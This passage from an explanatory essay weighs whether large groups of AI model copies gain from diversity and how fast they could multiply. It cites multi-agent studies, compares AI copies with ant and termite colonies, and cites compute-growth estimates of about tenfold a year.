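Doubters can reply that human organizations also benefit from differences among their members. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two varied agents could match or outperform 16 identical ones. Genewein and colleagues accept that it's an open question whether a group of similar copies can gain what people gain from specializing. They also note that even very fast AI researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

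But copies don't have to stay uniform. A company could give one copy the equivalent of many lifetimes of experience in a specialty, then copy that specialist as often as it liked. Different instructions can also help. Yang and colleagues gave agents different personas and raised the accuracy of the agents' vote by about 1 to 6 percentage points on two sets of questions. Their agents used small models and answered short questions, so the study shows little about long projects that split into many parts. Adding weaker models to a group for variety can cancel the benefit. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried thousands of mixtures, and none did significantly better than a team of copies of the best model.

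Doubts about large groups of AI copies are probably justified when the copies all answer the same question and nobody can check the result. The case for large groups is much stronger when the work divides easily or a right answer is easy to recognize.

Ants and termites took tens of millions of years to become common, and they never colonized the open sea or the coldest land. This history might also seem reassuring, because if coordination among simple agents is that slow and limited, large groups of AI copies may be too.

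Populations of AI copies probably won't develop and spread as slowly as ants and termites did, because a company can redesign a model without waiting for useful genes to arise and become common. People are also already installing AI wherever they find it useful.

The limits on ant colonies may partly apply to AI copies. Large ant colonies probably depended on forests for food, and large numbers of AI copies depend on the supply of chips and electricity. But that supply is growing much faster than forests spread. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips multiply the available computing power by about 1.5 a year, higher spending by 2.5 and more efficient software by 3. The combined growth is about elevenfold a year, which they round down to tenfold. If this continued for five years, companies could run about 100,000 times as many copies of a model as they can now, though they might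 use much of the extra power for larger models instead.
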